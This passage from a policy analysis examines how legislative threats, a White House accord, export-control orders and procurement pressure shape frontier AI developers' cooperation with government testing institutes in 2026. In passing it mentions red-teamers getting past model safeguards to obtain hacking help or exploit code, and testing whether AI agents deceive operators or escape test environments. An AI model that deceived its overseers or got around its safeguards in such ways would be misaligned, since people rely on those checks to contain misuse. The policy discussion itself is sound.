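A developer might accept even this in exchange for an override. Suppose an override is worth 40 to a developer and a federal testing duty would cost it 15. An override without duties that has a 10 per cent chance of passing is worth 4 on average. If a package of both has a 40 per cent chance, it is worth 0.4 × (40 − 15) = 10, so the developer should lobby for the package. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found OpenAI the most supportive of the Senate talks. This calculation may help to explain that support, although OpenAI may simply have wanted federal rules, as Altman had told senators in 2023.

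Preemption therefore gives legislators real leverage, but they have been using it to get a statute passed. To support voluntary testing, preemption would have to depend on whether developers cooperated with CAISI in the meantime. None of the five proposals includes that condition. OpenAI's March 2025 plan did, but nobody in Congress seems to have adopted it.

On 16 October, Politico published a leaked AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic had supported SB 53, but its draft would override some state laws and make it hard to block a release. The company conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough". The episode suggests that Anthropic was willing to have a law but had preferences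 about its contents, and that the threat of a stricter law could still influence it.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants to make the government a permanent tester of AI. Her framework of 7 October has no legislative text, and a committee aide told Roll Call that penalties would emerge in negotiations (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The aide thought national-security experts should test whether AI can help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside testers could examine whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape a test environment. Earlier in the year, Cantwell had co-sponsored a bill to put CAISI into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. Within months she had moved from voluntary to compulsory testing. Developers should expect roughly the same shift if legislators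 conclude that voluntary testing is not enough.

### The accord of 29 September

Pressure for a law peaked in September 2026. After AI systems repeatedly broke into other organisations' computers, technology executives themselves were asking for regulation, PBS News reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Some House Democrats wanted to delay the coming recess until Congress passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. However, Congress had no consensus and Trump remained opposed, Roll Call reported in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

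On 29 September Trump instead had lunch with the heads or founders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, and they all signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company would put internal controls on its models, hire an independent auditor to check whether the controls worked, and set up a board committee to read the reports. Asked by a reporter why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." He called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*) but announced no penalty for breaking it.

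The accord includes a sentence to the effect that it may in time make sense to turn its steps into law. The European Commission's written warning to carmakers in 1999 tied a law to a missed target, but the American sentence sets no such condition. Taken literally, it allows for a law whether the steps work or fail, so a company has no particular reason to think that keeping its promise would protect it from legislation.

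Few of the surrounding remarks sounded like a threat. Vice President JD Vance preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the companies' principles but did not promise a bill. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start.

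Earlier that day Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, had asked the Senate to pass his bill for compulsory access by unanimous consent. Any one senator can block such a request, and Cruz did. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he thought the bill would give the new safety board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said federal standards must also deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". The bill did not yet have a number, and a failed request for unanimous consent is weak evidence of how a vote would have gone. That same day the Republican Josh Hawley had called in a newspaper article for compulsory testing before deployment.

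Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor of the bill, asked whether companies heading for the biggest stock-market flotations in history would restrain themselves at their shareholders' expense. The same question applies to voluntary testing, because delaying a major release costs a company most when it is about to sell its shares.

The companies may have signed the accord to forestall a law, but Lyon's explanation fits at least as well: officials turn to weak voluntary agreements when a binding measure is politically out of reach. It also accounts for how little the accord required. The order of events fits the first explanation. A draft that included a power to block releases became public in mid-September, executives signed a much milder document two weeks later, and the Speaker then pointed to that document when he declined to promise legislation. But Trump had opposed a law all along, and Cruz's objections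 had nothing to do with the accord, so the companies probably did not need it to stop Warner's bill.

The accord contributes little to CAISI's work because none of its four steps involves giving a model to government evaluators, and each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The signatories also differ from the institute's partners. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord, while Nvidia and Meta signed it but were not among the partners NIST named in May. If fear of a law produced the accord, the companies made a promise about auditors because that was what the president asked for. The same fear would benefit CAISI only if someone in government used it to ask for better access.

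### Dates for the promises

The September text had no deadlines. In early October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that would also include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Gold (2026) first reported the announcement in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

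On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines, which the White House then published. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

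The short deadlines are an improvement on the ten years and one loose measure of progress that the European carmakers were given. It will be clear in January whether a company has an auditor, but much harder to tell whether the auditor has found anything or whether the company has acted on it. Responsible Care failed on those last two points. The White House also hasn't said what happens to a company that misses a deadline.

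### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, finds that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but judges strong AI legislation much more likely. Campaign groups that favoured safety rules did well and the industry's groups did poorly, which matters because, in Glachant's model, a firm that can lobby cheaply has less reason to cooperate.

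Trump can still veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so the developers' incentive to cooperate now depends heavily on what would make him sign. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a testing law would cost a developer 100 and that before the election Congress had a 20 per cent chance of passing one. Suppose also that there is a 50 per cent chance Trump would sign it if the companies had let voluntary arrangements collapse, and a 20 per cent chance if they had kept them up. The law's chance of enactment is then 10 per cent if companies refuse and 4 per cent if they cooperate, so cooperation is worth 6. If the election raises Congress's chance to 60 per cent, the chances of enactment become 30 and 12 per cent, and cooperation is worth 18.

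The election has tripled the stake without Trump changing his mind. But the result depends on whether he cares if the companies cooperate. There is some reason to think he does, because he has tied his reputation to self-policing and would look foolish if a signatory plainly abandoned it. That reasoning applies more directly to the accord than to CAISI's testing, which he hardly mentions.

The White House's record is more mixed than Trump's remarks about trust suggest. The Next Web reported that an early draft of his June 2026 order on advanced AI included 90 days of mandatory testing, which the final order replaced with a voluntary review. Warner welcomed the order but complained that the administration had been late to see the need to rebuild what it had "hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026). The administration might consider compulsory testing again after a bad enough accident.

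The election probably matters more for the states. Republicans could not pass an override that imposed no duties on developers, even though they controlled Congress, and from January any override will need Democratic votes. Cantwell, who is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, helped lead the effort to strike the moratorium in 2025. Her framework would give developers federal testing without promising them relief from state law. Developers who want a single national rule will have to accept more in return, most likely compulsory testing.

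Until then the state laws stand, and legislators in California and New York can tighten them. New York's law takes effect on 1 January, the day after the companies' deadline for hiring auditors and two days before the new Congress meets. Legislators in both states will then have developers' incident reports and published frameworks, which they lacked when they wrote the laws. That should make stricter bills easier to draft and harder to dismiss as uninformed about the technology. But unless a state says that working with CAISI will count in a developer's favour, a stricter bill will give developers a reason to hire lobbyists and improve their paperwork, and hardly any reason to send CAISI their models earlier.

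## Which other government powers stand behind a voluntary request?

In the spring of 2026, Congress and the state legislatures posed little threat to a developer that refused CAISI, but the executive branch already held powers over the same companies under laws that Congress had passed for other purposes. In June it used one of those powers, and within hours two of the most capable models in the world went offline for every customer.

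An agency can use such a power without a vote, long before a legislature could act. It can often aim at one company, which avoids the free riding that weakens the threat of a general law. Courts and the public may get little chance to object in time. The powers that developers had to reckon with in 2026 differ a good deal on these points:

| Power | Legal basis | Speed | Can it target one firm? | Who can check it |
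|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Immediate | Yes | Courts, after the event; the letter is private |
| Supply-chain designation | Procurement laws on risky suppliers | Days or weeks | Yes | Courts, which can suspend it within weeks |
| Testing as a condition of sale to government | The government's freedom to set contract terms | Weeks or months | Usually covers all sellers | Published terms; limited court review |
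| Emergency economic powers | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Days, once the president declares an emergency | Yes | Courts; the act exempts informational materials |
| Request from the White House or an intelligence agency | None needed | Immediate | Yes | Hardly anyone, as there is no decision to appeal |
| EU AI Act | EU regulation of 2024 | Slow | General duties, enforced firm by firm | EU courts; the law is public |

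### The agreements of May 2026

Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company kept from general release because of its strong hacking abilities, alarmed the White House that spring. On 4 May The New York Times reported that Trump was considering government oversight of new models, according to Reuters' *White House considers vetting AI Models before they are released, NYT reports*. The next day CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Axios noted the timing in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

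The sequence looks like a threat followed by three signatures. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which drew on sources at the top companies, reported that the labs saw a need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps". Few statements in the record come closer to describing the shadow of hierarchy. But the sources were anonymous, and they were explaining why the companies cooperated with the White House's new effort, not why anyone signed with CAISI. They also said the companies wanted to get the models' defensive tools to security teams sooner.

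The talks must have begun before the press reports, because three agreements can't be negotiated in a day and NIST had by then also finished renegotiating its older deals with OpenAI and Anthropic. A threat could still have played a part, because some companies heard about the plans before the newspapers did. The White House had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the week before, and Anthropic dates its work with the government on the new approach to about 21 April. However, Google is the only one of the three new signatories on the list of companies briefed.

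The threat of a US order explains Microsoft's case least well. On the day Microsoft announced its American agreement, it also announced one with AISI in Britain, where ministers had no bill and no comparable power over the company. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation* gave building trust in AI systems as the reason. A company would be unlikely to cite fear in a blog post, but fear of US action does not explain the British agreement. The prospect of an order may have sped up the American agreements without having prompted them.

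### The June order and its disclaimer

The White House abruptly postponed signing an order on advanced AI in late May, and Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). Officials had spent weeks arguing over how restrictive it should be. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to outside partners, and the signed order gave it 30, according to a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days.

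The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well a model can hack and a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA's director would decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would receive it early.

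Under the order, the 30 days run before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners", which could be weeks before the public sees it. Press accounts usually describe the 30 days instead as a preview before public release. The order sets no minimum period and no penalty for developers that don't take part.

Section 3 also includes a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. The disclaimer covers only powers that section 3 might have created, and section 5 preserves the authority agencies already have by law. A developer's lawyer who read the whole order on 2 June could therefore have correctly concluded that the Commerce Department had lost none of its power over exports.

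### Two models offline in an evening

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of approved security organisations. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

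The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), uses to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for something. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. BIS had used such letters mainly to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane.

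The two sides disagree about what led to the directive. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code.

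The order's legal basis is doubtful. Commerce cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The export rule concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet the letter covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

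Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a similar argument from the user's side. The regulations can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but a person who types a question into Fable never sees its code or its weights, the numbers that make it work. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, which Anthropic has complained about. Rozenshtein also considers the theory that some answers are controlled technology because they help people build cyber-weapons, and finds the order at least plausible on its face. However, the letter named only the models, not their answers.

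No court had time to rule on these questions. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls on 30 June, which left the customer little to gain from the suit. Members of Congress wrote to Lutnick and questioned BIS at a hearing, but neither step ended the controls immediately. For 18 days the order had the same effect as a licensing law, and only the officials who issued it could have ended it sooner. The public learned the letter's wording only because Bloomberg obtained it.

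### What Anthropic gave to end the ban

Lutnick's withdrawal letter listed three commitments from Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic gave more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), saying it would give "designated government partners" expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, lend them technical staff during tests, and set aside a significant amount of computing power for government research.

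The letter also contains the most explicit conditional threat to a developer in the American record. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The condition about commitments resembles the "if, and only if" that Halfteck finds in legislative threats. The condition about circumstances does not, because a company that keeps all its commitments could still face a new order. Spencer Fane adds that the letter gives no criteria for reimposing the requirement and provides no notice, hearing or appeal.

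In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, extended the threat to other companies. At a House hearing, a congressman asked him whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order (S&P Global, 2026). No British minister had said anything so direct, and Kessler could act immediately, while a minister promising a bill would have to wait for it to pass.

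It is much less clear what a company must do to avoid a ban. Anthropic cooperated with evaluators before the launch, when the US government and AISI both helped to test Fable's safeguards, but the ban came anyway. If Sacks is right, it came because Anthropic refused a request to withdraw a product that was already on sale. A developer could conclude from this that testing protects nobody, or that testing is only the first thing officials will ask for and the danger comes with the next request.

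### OpenAI accepts a smaller launch

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked it to limit the launch to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before release. The day before the news broke, Sam Altman had discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

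OpenAI complied. On 26 June it gave the model to about 20 companies and told the government who they were. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but had not expected officials to approve customers one by one. The company wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, and that it had agreed because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". OpenAI fully launched the model on 9 July, after CAISI had run further tests. During those tests, OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions.

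The request had no legal force, and the published accounts don't show anyone threatening OpenAI with an export order. A threat hardly seems necessary, since the official whose opinion OpenAI needed had signed the order against its main competitor 12 days before he spoke to Altman. Still, OpenAI had been showing the government its plans since before that order. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos. OpenAI may have wanted officials' view of a dangerous model even without the risk of an export order, but it seems less likely that it would have let them vet its customers.

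### The framework that nobody outside may read

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline and went through it with companies at the White House on 4 August. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to it. The June order classifies the benchmarks and the process behind them, but not the framework. An official told Axios that the framework being unclassified did not mean the White House would "broadcast" it "to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

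It is unclear whether the companies even had a part in writing the White House framework. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting, while Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The reports could both be right if they refer to different versions. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. If so, the companies were agreeing to roughly what they already did.

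Secrecy makes the framework less effective at supporting cooperation. A smaller developer cannot know whether its next model is covered or what it should do to avoid Kessler's tools, so it has reason to fear them but no guidance on how to behave. The participants know the terms, but outsiders cannot check whether the participants keep to them. Companies in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme at least signed codes that anybody could read.

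### Losing the government as a customer

The government can also hurt a developer by refusing to buy from it. In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a legal label for suppliers who might compromise government systems. The company had asked for assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government would not accept any restrictions. The label shut Anthropic out of Pentagon business. Yet within two months, Axios reported, the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the label and use Anthropic's new models.

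Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes the results in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models made it a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

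Courts can check this power, sometimes quickly. The Californian court provisionally blocked the designation on 26 March, the month Anthropic sued, but the later rulings on the two designations went in opposite directions. The dispute was never about testing, and Anthropic's agreement with CAISI stayed in force throughout. CAISI renegotiated it while the Pentagon was blacklisting the company. A good record with evaluators in one department evidently counted for little in another, so the designation gave other developers a reason to avoid disputes with the Pentagon but only a weak reason to send models to CAISI.

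Procurement could support testing more directly if officials made tests a condition of sale. In May the White House's cyber office was discussing a plan to have the Pentagon test any model that federal, state or local governments wanted to use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). A developer could avoid the tests by not selling to government, though few would want to. But the Pentagon would run the tests, and they could come after a model's public release, whereas CAISI wants to see models before release.

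### Emergency powers and an unusual request

According to a Harvard Law Review essay, emergency powers would have given the president an even weaker basis than export law for reaching Anthropic. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency block dealings with foreigners, and the Treasury has used it to stop the supply of some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred the use of the act against "informational materials", which arguably include a chatbot's answers, and the standing emergency order on information technology deals with imports. In 2023, however, President Biden imposed a duty to report on AI under another emergency law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which is for directing industry to national defence.

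In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. Unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, announced no pause. The companies wrote that they had told the government about the findings before telling the public, had restricted access to them, and were adding safeguards.

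Either the companies declined the main part of the request or they were doing something close to it without using the word. If they declined, the episode is rare evidence that a developer can publicly refuse a security agency and carry on. It would also fit the simple model, in which a company with a given stake will make small sacrifices but refuse large ones, since stopping a line of research while a rival might continue is a much larger sacrifice than withholding a finding.

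### Do European duties help institutes outside Europe?

Developers of the largest models also have binding duties under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a level that all the leading models exceed. The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (Enterprise DNA, 2026).

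Unlike CAISI or AISI, the European Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's courts can review those decisions. The procedures take time, and the same published duties apply to every company above the threshold.

None of this obliges a developer to give a model to AISI or CAISI. In the simple model, p and q are equal because the EU's AI Act applies whether or not a developer cooperates with the institutes, so the Act gives them no leverage. It could still help by lowering the cost of cooperation. A company that must test a model under the Act already has the staff, the secure access and much of the paperwork. If the Act covers 3 of the 5 that cooperation costs in the earlier example, the institutes need only a stake above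 2. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, also calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with some exceptions, and a government institute could be a convenient choice.

There is little sign of this effect so far. Five weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers began, Anthropic left AISI out of its tests of Mythos 5.1. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their first American agreements in August 2024, the month the Act entered into force, but its duties were then a year away and the Californian bill was much closer. CAISI is an unlikely partner for the Commission because its mandate includes resisting burdensome foreign regulation. The European duties probably leave developers better prepared for outside testing but no keener to give AISI or CAISI early access.

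### Is the framework voluntary in name only?

Several critics think the government now has a licensing system it will not admit to. Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, calls it a "backdoor licensing regime" built from older laws, and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, describes an informal one without consistent rules or limits on state power (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Spencer Fane's lawyers similarly argue that, because breaking an export order is a crime, a company cannot treat the framework as optional once Commerce has shown that it will issue one.

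In Axios's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official denied that anyone had approved OpenAI's full launch in July, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said the companies alone decided when to release their models, and pointed to the disclaimer in the June order. OpenAI also called its staggered launch voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case.

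The official is right about the law. No statute or order obliges a developer to submit a model, and Commerce withdrew the only licence requirement it had imposed. But the critics have the stronger argument about what a sensible executive would expect, mainly because Kessler told Congress that he has tools for companies that leave the voluntary path. In doing so, he attached a penalty to leaving it. The penalty is uncertain, and the courts might strike it down, but a developer about to launch its main product would lose weeks of sales before they did. The critics' argument would be weaker if a large developer stayed out of the framework, released a powerful model and heard nothing from Commerce.

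A licensing law might suit developers better than arbitrary orders. It would have published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal, none of which Anthropic had on 12 June. The company's statement that evening accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Fear of arbitrary orders can therefore make a company want a law, which makes the prospect of legislation less useful as a threat.

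### Do these powers help CAISI or bypass it?

The June events gave CAISI more to do. Its researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, and Lutnick lifted the controls. CAISI also ran the last tests of GPT-5.6 before its full launch. When a congresswoman pressed Kessler on whether BIS had done its own analysis of Fable, he said the job belonged to another part of the department, CAISI. If the institute's judgement can help free a company from a ban, developers have a reason to want its evaluators to know their models well.

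The June order barely involves CAISI. The NSA's director decides which models it covers, the Treasury and two security agencies run the framework, and NIST's only role is as the channel for the commerce secretary's advice. The benchmarks measure only hacking, while CAISI also tests for help with biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic promised its extra access to "designated government partners" but did not say that CAISI would be among them. Amazon's findings, not a government evaluator's, set off the ban.

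CAISI also sits in the same department as BIS, under the same secretary. This was already the case before 2026, but BIS had never used its powers against a model, so a bad test result could lead to little more than a private conversation. Now it could lead to a letter from BIS imposing an order. Suppose such an order would cost a developer 50, and that the chance of receiving one is 20 per cent if the developer refuses testing and 8 per cent if it cooperates. Its stake in cooperating is then 0.12 × 50 = 6, enough to cover a cost of 5. If officials may use the evaluators' findings as grounds for an order, the chance for a developer that cooperates might rise to 14 per cent. The stake then falls to 3, and the developer does better to refuse or to send a less revealing version of the model.

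The agreements give developers little assurance that test results will stay away from the export-control office, since NIST has announced no rule against sharing them. Such a rule would be hard to defend if a result were alarming enough, because the government tests models partly to learn when it should act.

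## Do developers cooperate because of the threat or for other reasons?

Fear of a law or an export order explains only part of a developer's decision to agree to tests, because the company also gains from them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the American institute almost two years before the Commerce Department used its export powers against a model, and three developers gave AISI early access while Britain had no bill. They may have wanted free testing by experts, knowledge that only governments hold, a good reputation with customers and investors, a say in future rules, or the goodwill of a large customer. Their staff may also have thought outside testing was right.

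### What a developer gains by cooperating

Free testing is the best-documented benefit developers get from cooperating. AISI's red team, the staff who attack models as a hostile user would, took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that companies try to fix what it finds and report back. Other testers respect the institute's work too, and several national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, its open-source testing software, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. If developers cooperate to get this testing, their cooperation should depend on the evaluators' skill and not on whether a bill is advancing.

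Government knowledge gives developers a reason to cooperate in only some fields, mainly weapons, because a company can hire hackers but cannot get officials' classified expertise that way. This reason should grow stronger as models approach weapons-related abilities, whatever legislators do.

Testing can also help a company's reputation. AISI published its findings on the first version of Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. Anthropic had claimed that the model was too dangerous to release, so confirmation from a government laboratory was valuable. But a company that cares mainly about its reputation has reason to carry out the parts of an agreement that outsiders can see and neglect the rest.

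Developers that cooperate to prevent a law are hard to tell apart from those that cooperate to influence it, because both motives grow stronger as a law becomes more likely. Once a law is certain, only developers that want to influence it still have a reason to cooperate.

Developers may have cooperated partly out of conviction from the start. The New York Times traces AISI to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them describing AI's acceleration and said that the pace "was surprising even to them". AISI has since hired people from OpenAI and Google, and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar pay at AI companies. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic who sold his stake after joining. Many people at AISI and the developers evidently share worries about AI, which would help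 cooperation survive a change of government.

These explanations lead to different expectations, although a real company could have several motives at once:

| Explanation | Who should join first | If a law becomes less likely | Should firms that want a law cooperate more? | What should deepen access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of law | Firms with most to lose from it | Cooperation falls | No, less | A likelier law that cooperation can prevent |
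| Free testing | Firms that most need outside testers | No change | No difference | Better evaluators |
| Government knowledge | Firms with the most dangerous models | No change | No difference | Models closer to weapons-related abilities |
| Reputation | Firms that sell on trust | No change while the public cares | No difference | Publicity, for the visible parts only |
| Influence over rules | Firms that expect rules soon | Cooperation falls | Yes | Officials starting to draft |
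| Staff conviction | Firms most worried about AI | No change | Probably | Signs of danger |
| Government as customer | Firms that sell it the most | No change | No difference | Larger contracts |

### Who signed, and who did not

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US institute in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed about twenty months later. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* concluded that every major American frontier lab was now taking part, but NIST's announcement did not name Meta.

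The order in which developers joined does not fit well with the idea that they cooperate to protect their government sales. Microsoft was a far bigger federal supplier than OpenAI or Anthropic but joined much later. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, although two of them had no agreement with CAISI. Anthropic also stayed in its agreement after the Pentagon blacklisted it, when it had much less government business to protect.

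Free testing also doesn't explain well why some companies cooperated before others. Companies with the least in-house expertise should have wanted outside testers most, yet OpenAI and Anthropic, which cooperated early, already had large safety teams. Perhaps a company needs such a team to make use of what evaluators tell it.

Meta's behaviour is hard to explain by the threat of law. It had more to fear than most developers from SB 1047, the Californian bill of 2024, because it let anyone download its models and could not control what people then did with them. Yet it did not sign a testing agreement that August, when OpenAI and Anthropic did. Meta may have been free riding, since it would have benefited if their agreements had made legislators less inclined to regulate. But if the threat can explain both signing and not signing, it is difficult to say what evidence would count against it.

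Staff conviction is a better explanation for the first two signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, than for Google DeepMind. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic largely out of concern about safety, and OpenAI had presented itself as safety-minded from the start. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, was at the Downing Street meeting, and in early 2024 the company gave AISI more access than its rivals did. But it did not sign with the American institute until two years later. Its leaders had the same beliefs in both countries, so something else must have caused the difference, perhaps the company's London headquarters.

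Once a developer publishes a model for download, evaluators can test it without an agreement. The AI Security Institute tested two such Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found their hacking abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A developer can still refuse access before release, when flaws are easiest to fix.

### Do companies that want a law cooperate more?

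Anthropic has the most favourable record on binding rules. It gave SB 1047 cautious support, endorsed SB 53 and accepted the idea of a statutory power to block unsafe releases. In the simple model, a company that wants a law has no reason to prevent it by cooperating. Yet Anthropic was among the first to sign, so it must have had another motive or feared a harsher law than the ones it supported. The bill it circulated in October, which would have made releases hard to block, suggests that it did fear a harsher law.

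OpenAI has supported federal rules since Altman's Senate testimony in 2023, but has resisted state rules. Fatima Faisal Khan notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders and two House members published their own draft. OpenAI also asked twice for relief from state law in return for federal testing. Its record is the best evidence for the influence explanation, because it treated testing and the content of future rules as parts of one negotiation.

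Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed licences for the most capable models in May 2023, about as strong a call for regulation as any large company has made. Microsoft did not sign an agreement with either institute until three years later. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, said in August 2024 that California should probably pass SB 1047, but xAI had no agreement with the American institute until May 2026.

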